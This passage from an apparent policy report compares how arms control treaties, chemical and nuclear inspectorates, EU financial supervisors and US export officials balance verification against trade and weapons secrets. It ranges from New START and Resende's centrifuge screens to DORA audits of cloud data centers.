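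The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

### The quarrel over converted launchers and bombers

The main public dispute during the years of inspections was about how the United States had met the treaty's limits, not about warhead covers. The United States had converted 56 Trident II launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted. In February 2018, when both countries had to be within the limits, Russia said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had left out four missile silos by calling them "training silos".

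Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that follows Russia's arsenal, examined the complaint. As the site understood it, the U.S. Navy had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and had bolted the tube covers shut. A crew could reverse both steps. The United States argued that the treaty did not require a permanent change and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes. The site at first held that Russia probably had a point, but became less sure after a reader pointed out a treaty passage that offers several methods of conversion. The American work seemed to fit at least one of them.

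Russia worried that the Americans could later undo the conversion of the tubes. Secrecy was not the issue, because the treaty entitled Russian inspectors to look into converted tubes. By March 2019, the Russian ambassador in Washington was saying that Russia would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with the complaint. Even so, the two countries extended it for five years in February 2021.

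The website's description of Russia's 2018 complaints does not mention covers, and the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 lists no violations involving them. That list is weak evidence that the covers worked well, because by then nobody had inspected a missile for more than four years. Inspectors also had to keep what they saw confidential, so a complaint could have appeared only in the inspection reports. Details of the START I disputes over covers are public partly because somebody leaked the American cables.

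### How the inspections ended

The State Department counted 328 New START inspections by the two countries combined. Each country was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years, so they evidently used nearly all the inspections available to them before the pandemic. In March 2020 they agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19, and never resumed them.

In August 2022, as the two sides were discussing a restart, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It complained that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. Russia relied on a clause that allows a country to exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances. The American analysis had described such exemptions as infrequent, citing as examples an air base supporting a military operation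 and a site damaged by a natural disaster.

President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. On 28 February, Russia formally notified the United States and stopped sending it data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld data on its own forces that spring and, from June, stopped sending notices of changes such as missile movements. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

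In its report, the State Department has high confidence that Russia did not go far over the limits in 2024, but considers it possible that Russia had slightly more than 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could evidently rule out a large violation but not a small one. When Type One inspections stopped, the United States no longer received the number of warheads on each missile at a base, and it lost the chance to check up to ten of those numbers a year. The department accepts that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, but says the risk of exposure might have deterred Russia from making false declarations.

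The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date that its terms allowed. Russia did not cite fear of revealing its warhead designs as a reason for stopping inspections. Broader concerns about secrecy may have played some part. When Putin announced the suspension, he said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and that it was absurd for the same countries to ask to inspect Russia's nuclear sites. Covers over the warheads would not stop inspectors at such a base from seeing where the bombers stood and perhaps how well the base was defended.

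## Protecting trade secrets in chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants

The governments that opened their missile bases to inspectors under New START gave up some secrecy but learned about the other side's missiles. A company that makes pesticides or enriches uranium gets no such return, and it alone bears the loss if an inspector notices which catalyst it uses and a competitor finds out. Its government may also have weapons work to protect, so the rules for both kinds of plant have had to cover trade secrets and weapons secrets.

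### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

In 1984 Vice President George Bush went to Geneva with a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes its central proposal as challenge inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Other governments were shocked, because until then countries had checked arms agreements with satellites and spies. Covington (1991), the senior chemical officer on the American Joint Staff, argues, however, that "anywhere, any time" went well beyond what the United States had intended, and that the draft covered only places under government control. That limit would have favored the United States, whose chemical companies were private, over the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories.

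By the end of the decade the United States was moving toward a compromise. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* mentions a British proposal for managed access, in which the host could shroud equipment or admit inspectors only to randomly chosen parts of a building. On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan submitted a joint draft on challenge inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covington explains that under this plan the two sides could negotiate over access for up to six and a half days, and that the host would have the final say but would have to offer the inspectors an alternative wherever it refused access.

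France and Germany thought this protected the host too much, while China and the non-aligned countries were surprisingly supportive. Some critics warned that the treaty would be as weak as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections. The final text partly addressed these objections. The host must provide access within four and a half days after the inspectors land, and it is no longer given the final say. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors see, but the text does not specify who prevails if they cannot agree. In practice the host would usually prevail because it controls physical access, much as it would under the test ban treaty.

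### What the practice inspections found

Britain tried out managed access before its allies adopted it. In 1990, the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office finished a two-year series of six practice inspections at government sites. According to Hansard (1990), the aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites.

Cooper (1990) recalls in *Inspections on Request* that in the first attempts, inspectors had to fight for access at every step and grew angry when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more. The British teams then devised random selective access, in which the host limits how many places the inspectors may enter but lets them choose which ones.

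At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20 percent of the visible bunkers to inspect. The inspectors then waited while staff went in to mask whatever was too revealing, and checked that nobody carried anything out. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, but the inspectors could look for chemical weapons there without learning how many nuclear weapons the station held. At a second site, where Britain designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and again let the inspectors choose 20 percent. They shrouded objects in each zone, and judged every shrouded object too small to hold anything relevant. Although the inspection team included a nuclear scientist, by Cooper's account the inspectors could not work out what the building was for.

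If inspectors enter eight of forty zones, chosen at random, and always recognise a forbidden item when they enter its zone, they have a 20% chance of finding an item kept in only one zone. This is less favorable than Cooper's claim that letting inspectors choose zones freely all but ruled out chemical weapons in any of them.

| Zones containing forbidden items | Chance that inspectors enter at least one |
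|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A host that had put a few shells in a single room would have escaped detection four times out of five, so the inspectors could not honestly have reported that the building was clean. In some very sensitive zones, the hosts opened only a share of the sub-zones. If that share was also 20 percent, the chance of finding one small object in such a zone was 4 percent. The method is better suited to finding production, which needs reactors, storage and waste treatment and would be hard to confine to one zone in forty. It may also deter a government that considers a one in five chance of exposure too high.

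*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a workshop at which a British Foreign Office official drew lessons from the whole series. He concluded that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully. He advised hosts to be open about everything that is not secret, because this makes their refusals more credible. But when a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that it was leading them away from something. He recommended that inspectors follow paper trails, ask about anomalies, and treat their instruments as an aid.

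Canada also held a trial inspection, at a Merck Frosst drug factory in Quebec, partly to examine the effect on confidential business information. Britain extended its practice inspections to civil chemical plants, and CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* dates the report on them to June 1991. By 2002, at least eight countries, including the United States, had run practice challenge inspections. According to Tucker, all of these used teams of about ten people, but a large chemical complex might need many more. The planners of his workshop assumed 30. Ten visitors are easier to escort than 30, so the trials probably made protecting secrets look easier than it would be.

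### The timetable of a challenge inspection

Under the convention, a state that suspects another sends its inspection request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. By contrast, under the test ban treaty, 22 council members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

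Part X of the Verification Annex sets the deadlines below, which apply to undeclared sites and run from the team's arrival in the country. The full text is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
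| 24 hours after | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The host provides access inside the requested boundary |

The inspection may last up to 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Access is much faster at a declared chemical plant, where the host must bring the team to the site within 24 hours and may spend no more than three hours on the briefing and the inspection plan.

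The long wait at an undeclared site comes from negotiating the boundary, which the annex calls the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line around the place it suspects, at least ten meters outside any building and without cutting through a security fence. If the host objects, it may propose a different line, but that line must enclose all of the original. The host can therefore keep the inspectors farther away during the negotiation, but it cannot exclude a suspect building. If there is no agreement after 72 hours at the site, the host's line becomes final, but the host must still give access inside the original line.

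During the negotiation the team can work in a strip up to 50 meters wide around the outside of the site. It may take samples of air, soil and waste water there and point its instruments inward. It also watches the exits, logs traffic, takes photographs and may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. The host may cover part of a truck's load but must then try to show that the load has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

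A guilty host would have to act before the inspectors reached the gate. With the minimum notice, it has 24 hours before it must start recording departing vehicles, and up to 48 hours before inspectors arrive to watch them. That is enough time to drive away a stock of shells, but probably not to dismantle a production line and remove the residues from its drains. Inspectors are also not allowed to search people or the private cars they leave in, so staff could carry out notebooks and small samples at any time.

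### What the host may cover, and what it then owes

Inside the perimeter, the host must allow as much access as it can, subject to much the same constitutional limits as under the test ban treaty. Paragraph 48 of Part X lists ways to protect secrets, several of which suit a factory better than a missile base. Staff may clear papers from offices, log off computers and turn off gauges. The gauges on a chemical reactor would show an inspector the process temperature and pressure, which could be worth more to a competitor than a photograph of the vessel.

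The host may also use random selective access and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Wherever it covers something or gives less than full access, it must give the inspectors another way to check, as under the test ban treaty. The annex suggests lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

The host may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, and the substances these break down into. Suppose a state accuses a pesticide factory of making the nerve agent sarin, which breaks down into characteristic compounds that can remain in drains and soil. The inspectors take a sample from a waste pipe, and the instrument shows only whether it contains those compounds. They learn nothing about the pesticide's ingredients, but a negative result from a pipe they chose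 themselves is good evidence that this production line has not made sarin.

Restricting an instrument to listed chemicals protects an innocent company very well, but it can also hide a weapons programme that uses unlisted ones, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The Novichok agents, one of which Russia used in the 2018 attack in Britain, were not on the lists until the members added them in 2019. Before then, inspectors using such an instrument could have examined a Novichok plant and found nothing to report.

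After the inspection, the team reports on how much access and cooperation it received. Detailed findings stay with the OPCW's staff under special protection, and the team may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

### An inspection that nobody has requested

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had never asked for inspectors. Tucker mentions several reasons a government might hold back, including the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. There has been no shortage of suspicious places to inspect. Syria declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, information given to the OPCW suggests that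 more than 100 others may have been involved. OPCW staff now plan to visit all of them, with the agreement of the government that replaced Assad's.

Part X has therefore never been tested on a host with something to lose. The closest evidence comes from routine inspections of declared sites. By mid-June 1999 the OPCW had carried out more than 500 of these inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants. Smithson reports that the United States was the most difficult host. At one early inspection, US escorts would not lend the inspectors an electrical adapter or let them buy one, because an adapter was not on the list of approved equipment.

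Some American restrictions affected the count of weapons. The escorts would not let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. Officials admitted privately that the containers were not all equally full and that some of the agent had evaporated, so weighing them would have embarrassed the government by showing that its declaration was inaccurate. The inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound, which might not reveal that a host had replaced some of the agent with water. India later balked at weighing equipment too, and Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions.

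Congress also weakened the convention at home. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows the president to deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives members no such right. The same law forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. Officials had informally agreed with other governments that companies must declare certain mixtures starting at a concentration of 30 percent, but the law raised that threshold to 80 percent, so fewer plants would be open to inspection.

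Smithson argues that chemical companies were not to blame for these exemptions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had helped design the inspections and called the burden reasonable, and it did not ask for any of the three exemptions, the broadest of which protects national security rather than trade secrets. Individual businessmen were less united. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a hearing in April 1997, lists a vice president of the Dixie Chemical Company among the witnesses at a session whose opening remarks called the treaty "dangerously flawed".

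### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, the American administration was working with other countries in the 1990s to add verification to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, drawing on the chemical rules. Negotiations on a protocol began in Geneva in 1995. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text in 2001. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to randomly chosen ones, and face investigations if another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

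American drug companies had campaigned against the random visits, and their fears had some basis. A chemical manufacturer can let inspectors test a waste pipe for sarin without giving away its product. But if a company makes a drug with a modified microbe, the microbe itself may be the trade secret, and a swab could pick up living cells that someone else could grow. A visit could also harm a company's reputation, as the Russian media's accusations against Pfizer had shown.

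The American government justified its decision by arguing that the protocol would put confidential business information at risk, would not catch cheats, and would endanger biological defense work. The objection about cheating had substance. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and then sterilise the equipment, and the same fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next. Inspectors who found a fermenter and no anthrax would have learned very little. The government also had its own reasons to avoid inspections of its defense work. That September, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb for research.

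European governments also had large drug companies, but they were prepared to accept the protocol. If fear for trade secrets had been the decisive obstacle, they should have objected as strongly as the United States did. The drug companies' opposition made it easier for the United States to refuse, and it denied the protocol the kind of support that the chemical industry had given the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the United States probably would have rejected the protocol even if the drug companies had been neutral, because its government did not believe the inspections would work and had its own secrets to protect.

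### What a centrifuge gives away

Uranium enrichment plants are easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can weigh everything that enters and leaves. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge has a tall, thin cylinder, or rotor, that spins a uranium gas at very high speed inside a casing. The slightly heavier uranium-238 collects nearer the wall, so gas taken from nearer the center contains a little more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many with pipes to form a cascade.

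An engineer can learn a lot about a centrifuge by looking at it. The theoretical limit on its output is proportional to *L* × *v*⁴, where *L* is the rotor's length and *v* is the speed of its wall, although output rises less steeply with speed in real machines. The casing shows roughly how long and wide the rotor is. The wall speed is π times the rotor's diameter times the number of turns per second, so a rotor 15 centimeters wide that turns 1,000 times a second has a wall speed of about 470 meters per second. Somebody who saw the casing and learned the frequency from the power supply could estimate the wall speed, then guess which materials were strong enough for the rotor.

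A centrifuge's design would interest both a competitor and a government that wanted to make nuclear weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Hiding a centrifuge can therefore serve the purpose of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as the company's interests.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out safeguards inspections to check that civilian uranium is not used in weapons. At an enrichment plant, its inspectors have to detect three kinds of cheating: taking uranium from the declared stock, secretly enriching undeclared uranium, and enriching uranium to a higher level than declared. They do not need to know how the centrifuge rotor works to do this.

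For the first, inspectors can do most of their work outside the cascade hall. All the uranium fed into the plant must come out either as product or as waste, and so must all the uranium-235. With *F*, *P* and *W* for the amounts of feed, product and waste, and *x* for the fraction of uranium-235 in each:

*F* = *P* + *W*

*F* × *x*F = *P* × *x*P + *W* × *x*W

If a plant separates 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium into product with 4 percent uranium-235 and waste with 0.3 percent, it should yield about 1,110 kilograms of product. If inspectors weigh only 1,000 kilograms, some uranium is missing or still in the pipes. But if the operator secretly brings in an extra cylinder of uranium and removes the product made from it, the declared quantities still balance. Inspectors need to enter the cascade hall to detect this, or to detect that someone has reconnected a cascade to enrich uranium further.

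### Unannounced visits to the cascade hall

Governments argued for more than ten years over whether inspectors could do so, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, to settle the question. After two and a half years they agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). A participant recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that he was still negotiating this access with governments in 1985.

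Inspectors visit the rest of the plant regularly. They may also turn up a limited number of times a year, roughly four to twelve depending on the plant's size, and ask to enter the cascade hall. The operator must let them in within two hours. The inspectors follow an agreed route, compare the pipework with the plans, and can check the enrichment of the gas from outside the pipes, but they do not open the machines.

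Two hours gives staff time to put away papers or cover a sensitive part, but not to disconnect a rebuilt cascade. Limiting the number of visits reduces both how much inspectors can learn about the technology and their chance of catching a short violation. If visits fall on random days, twelve a year have about a 64 percent chance of hitting a given 30-day period, while four have about a 29 percent chance. A violation that leaves altered pipework or traces of highly enriched uranium is easier to catch because inspectors can still find the evidence later.

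This arrangement let inspectors conclude with reasonable confidence that a cascade was connected as declared and was not making weapons-grade uranium at the time of a visit. In return, the six countries let international inspectors see the outside of their centrifuges, a concession Brazil later refused to make.

### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was building an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to make fuel for its power reactors. IAEA inspectors visited several times that spring, but Brazil did not let them see the centrifuges. According to Agência Brasil, the Brazilian science ministry said this was the only area closed to inspectors during visits in February and March. Brazil claimed that its centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the technology if inspectors saw it. It offered to allow tests of the uranium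 entering and leaving the plant, as well as tests in the surrounding area. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that they did not suspect Brazil of seeking weapons but that its refusal set a bad precedent. Iran's enrichment work was causing alarm at the time, and Iran could have cited any exception made for Brazil.

In October the two sides tried a compromise that would let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while panels hid the other components. The Arms Control Association reported that the head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". On 19 October three experts spent a day at the plant to judge whether the panels would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They also checked the building against the design information Brazil had supplied. The IAEA then accepted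 the arrangement, which ended the dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

The covers were well chosen because they hid the rotor's dimensions, a valuable secret that inspectors do not need to know. Inspectors could still see the pipes and valves, which show how the machines are connected and where somebody could attach an extra cylinder. They could also weigh and analyse the uranium entering and leaving the process. Inspectors can also check for highly enriched uranium by wiping surfaces for dust, since a leak of highly enriched gas leaves particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards.

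The panels made it harder for inspectors to estimate how much the plant could produce. Engineers express that capacity in separative work units, which measure the effort of enrichment. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much in 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. If a plant declared 100,000 units a year but its machines were secretly 30 percent better, the extra 30,000 units would be enough for about five bombs a year. The operator would still need undeclared uranium, a suitable arrangement of pipes and a way to get the product out unnoticed, all of which inspectors could look for at Resende. Even without the panels, seeing the casings would have given inspectors only a rough idea of the machines' output.

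The critics were less satisfied. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* points out that every enrichment plant has some uranium unaccounted for, and that at Resende the amount could be considerable. Inspectors have to decide whether the amount is plausible, which is harder if they do not know the size and number of the machines that might be holding the uranium.

The group also thought Brazil could hardly be worried that the IAEA would leak industrial secrets, and was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. In December 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert wanted at home for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the group cites evidence that he and others had helped Brazil too. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports rumors that the centrifuges were based on an early Urenco design or one from Pakistan, though Brazil's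 science minister insisted the technology was entirely Brazilian.

The suspicion may be right, but it does not bear directly on whether the plant was making bomb material. A stolen centrifuge can produce reactor fuel just as an original one can. Knowing its origin would help trace the black market in nuclear technology, and the panels hid that evidence from inspectors. The IAEA's acceptance is therefore easier to defend as a judgment about uranium at one plant than as a rule for all plants. If the agency already suspected a country of hiding nuclear work, knowing the supplier could lead it to other buyers or to a second plant.

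### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

The dispute at Resende was about ordinary safeguards at a declared plant. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, the IAEA wanted to visit other places too. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each country can accept by a separate agreement. The protocol lets inspectors go to more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. Brazil had not signed one at the time of the dispute.

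The preamble to Britain's version, published by the UK Government (2024), recalls that the agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". It also says that inspectors' activities should be no more frequent or intensive than their purpose requires.

Under Article 7 of the model text, a state can request managed access, and the state and the IAEA must then make arrangements to protect commercially sensitive information, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of information that could help others build weapons. A state may tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need such arrangements. A centrifuge manufacturer, for instance, could warn the agency about its rotor workshop before anyone asks to enter, so that inspectors expect screens there.

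The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This standard is stricter than the chemical convention's, which requires a host that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors but doesn't require that the effort succeed. Under Article 7, a screen is acceptable only if the inspectors can still reach a conclusion. At the rotor workshop, they might agree not to see the drawings or measure a rotor, but they would still need to wipe surfaces to test for uranium and satisfy themselves that no cascade was running behind the screen.

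The article does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the state and the IAEA may disagree about a particular door. The agency has some leverage because each year it states whether it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and it can withhold that conclusion if the state keeps the door shut.

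## How regulators already inspect data centers

Some regulators of data centers can fine the companies they inspect and take them to court, which the IAEA cannot do to the owner of an enrichment plant. In the European Union, financial supervisors may enter the buildings where cloud companies process banks' data, and the European Commission may test AI models from outside. American officials abroad check whether exported AI chips are where the buyer claimed. In European inspections, the company generally has to show inspectors what they ask for, and the law forbids the inspectors to pass it on. These inspections make little use of covers and closed rooms.

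### Financial supervisors at cloud companies

Banks and insurers rent much of their computing from a few cloud companies, so a failure at one of them could disrupt the whole financial industry. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which lets financial supervisors oversee the technology companies that the industry depends on most. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly choose these companies, and one of the three serves as Lead Overseer for each company.

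The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). PwC Legal also names Equinix and InterXion, which rent space to companies that install their own computers. An inspector at their sites could examine the locks and the power supply, but the landlord may not know what the tenants' machines are doing.

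An inspection starts with a written decision that, much like an inspection mandate, states the subject, purpose and starting date. The decision must also list the penalties the company risks and state its right to have the EU's Court of Justice review the decision. The overseer gives reasonable notice unless there is an emergency or notice would defeat the inspection's purpose. Inspectors may enter any business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They may examine all systems, networks, devices and data that contribute to services for financial firms.

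Under the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), the inspection team writes a report, gives it to the company to verify, and discusses the main findings at a closing meeting. Within three months the overseer issues non-binding recommendations. The company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the overseer must publish the company's name if the explanation is inadequate.

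If a company refuses to cooperate with the inspection, the overseer must wait at least 30 days and then impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with a yearly turnover of 100 billion euros would pay up to 2.7 million euros a day, or about 500 million in all. It might accept that cost to protect a secret worth billions. The threat of losing customers is probably more effective, because national supervisors can require banks to end their contracts with a company that opposes an inspection.

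### How the supervisors protect secrets

The guide excludes problems with services to customers outside finance. But in a shared data center, the same equipment may serve a bank and a hospital, and DORA does not allow the company to keep inspectors out for that reason. The company can comment on the overseer's yearly plan before it becomes final and describe how it would affect other customers. The overseer must try to minimize disruption to those customers, though this duty does more to protect their service than their secrets.

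The main protection for secrets is in Article 55 of DORA. It imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for the supervising authorities, including outside auditors and experts (Advisera, *Full Text of DORA Regulation*). The next paragraph of the article forbids them to disclose protected information to anyone else unless EU or national law provides for it (Springlex, *Article 55 Professional secrecy*). This resembles Ichimasa's proposal to control who sees the information that test ban inspectors collect.

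It also has the same weakness, since each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Staff from the EU authorities and several national ones may sit on the team, and the overseer sends its recommendations to the national supervisors of every financial firm that uses the company. Under Better Regulation's *Guideline 8* (2024), the overseer should tell those supervisors who the inspectors are at least three weeks before an inspection, except in urgent cases, so many officials may know about it in advance.

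It is too early to judge how well this works. According to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026), the authorities drafted their plans for 2026 and set up examination teams by the end of 2025. They do not appear to have announced a completed inspection, but one could have taken place without public knowledge because the recommendations are confidential.

### Banks' audits of their suppliers

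Banks can also inspect a cloud company themselves. If a service supports a critical function, such as payments, DORA requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site.

These rights are limited because the contract must also let the two sides agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect other clients' rights. For example, if an auditor wants to examine a storage system that holds the records of a bank and a drug company, the cloud company could instead supply an independent report on how well the system separates its customers' data. This is a commercial version of the test ban treaty's alternative means. An unsatisfied bank can in principle move to another supplier, but such moves are difficult, which is partly why DORA exists.

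Separate audits by hundreds of banks would be a burden and show many outsiders how a cloud company guards its buildings. DORA mentions pools of auditors, and a supplementary 2024 Commission regulation explicitly allows banks to organise joint audits. Some were already doing so. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017, and Amazon Web Services announced on its security blog that it had completed the group's 2023 audit. Such announcements confirm that outsiders have audited a large cloud company, but contain little detail about what the auditors saw.

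Banks and overseers can also use certificates a company has obtained from other auditors. For AI, these certificates would leave gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines widely used security standards and finds that none was designed for training advanced models. For example, they don't define model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as critical data. They also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training so they can restart after a fault. An auditor could therefore honestly certify a data center without checking who can copy the model.

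Banks' audit rights can extend to AI developers. On 31 July 2026 the three EU authorities published a statement on the risks that the most capable AI models pose to financial firms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement adds no legal duties for AI companies but reinforces the terms that banks must put in their contracts, including audit and inspection rights. A developer whose model supports a bank's payments would have to accept an audit of that service, but the bank would have no obvious right to inspect an unreleased model being trained in the same building.

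### The limits of EU powers abroad

Many of the companies on the Dora third-party list have their headquarters and much of their equipment in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited, even though the list includes some European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations and Google Cloud EMEA.

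DORA lets the overseer inspect a site outside the EU if the site serves EU financial firms, the visit is necessary, the company consents and the host country's authority does not object. Inspectors may enter the site and copy records, but they lose their usual powers to seal rooms, summon staff to explain a document or demand records of telephone and data traffic.

If the overseer cannot inspect, it has to rely on the facts available, record how this affected its work, and take that into account in its recommendations. Test ban inspectors shut out of a missile depot are in a similar position. A cloud company must admit the team in Frankfurt but can refuse it in Virginia, even though both sites may hold the same secrets.

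### American checks on exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, largely to keep them from the Chinese military. Officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to find out whether the buyer is a genuine business and whether the goods are where they should be. The officials generally have no legal right to enter in the host country, so they need cooperation from the buyer and often from the host government.

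In China, the two governments arrange visits under a 2004 understanding, and Chinese officials attend. In October 2022, the Commerce Department adopted a policy to discourage governments from obstructing checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the department begins adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days, it begins moving the buyer to the Entity List, under which exporters need a license for most or all American goods. An honest company can therefore lose its supplies because its government refused a visit, which gives companies a reason to press their governments to let inspectors in.

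The department set up a more formal arrangement for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered approved operators in certain countries faster access to chips, without a separate license for every shipment. Four American agencies would consider whether an applicant agreed to on-site checks by American officials, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. They would also examine the applicant's customers, suppliers and plan for protecting the technology. The host government also had to give assurances, so an operator could not join the program against that government's wishes.

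The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation issued in January 2025, then rewrote the program. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule still had not been rescinded in February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm. Officials now attach many of the same conditions to individual licenses or to agreements with particular countries. When they authorized exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, they promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase that doesn't specify how often anyone will visit.

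The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also changed its policy on China in January. It now reviews applications to export chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them. According to Morgan Lewis, one condition is that recipients screen their own customers, so that nobody on an American blacklist or linked to a foreign military uses the chips remotely. An official visiting the site can confirm that the chips are in the right building, but not who is using them over the internet. The evidence for that is in the customer records, which the operator itself keeps.

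Guidance from May 2026 confirms that the license requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that genuine data center operators already using such chips may continue until further notice if they otherwise follow the rules.

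China objects not only to the visits but also to the idea that American law governs what happens to a chip on Chinese soil. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. It suggests that each side promise to share accurate information the other needs to obey its own laws, without endorsing those laws. This might produce useful records, but it would not give American officials a right to enter the data center.

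### Testing models under the AI Act

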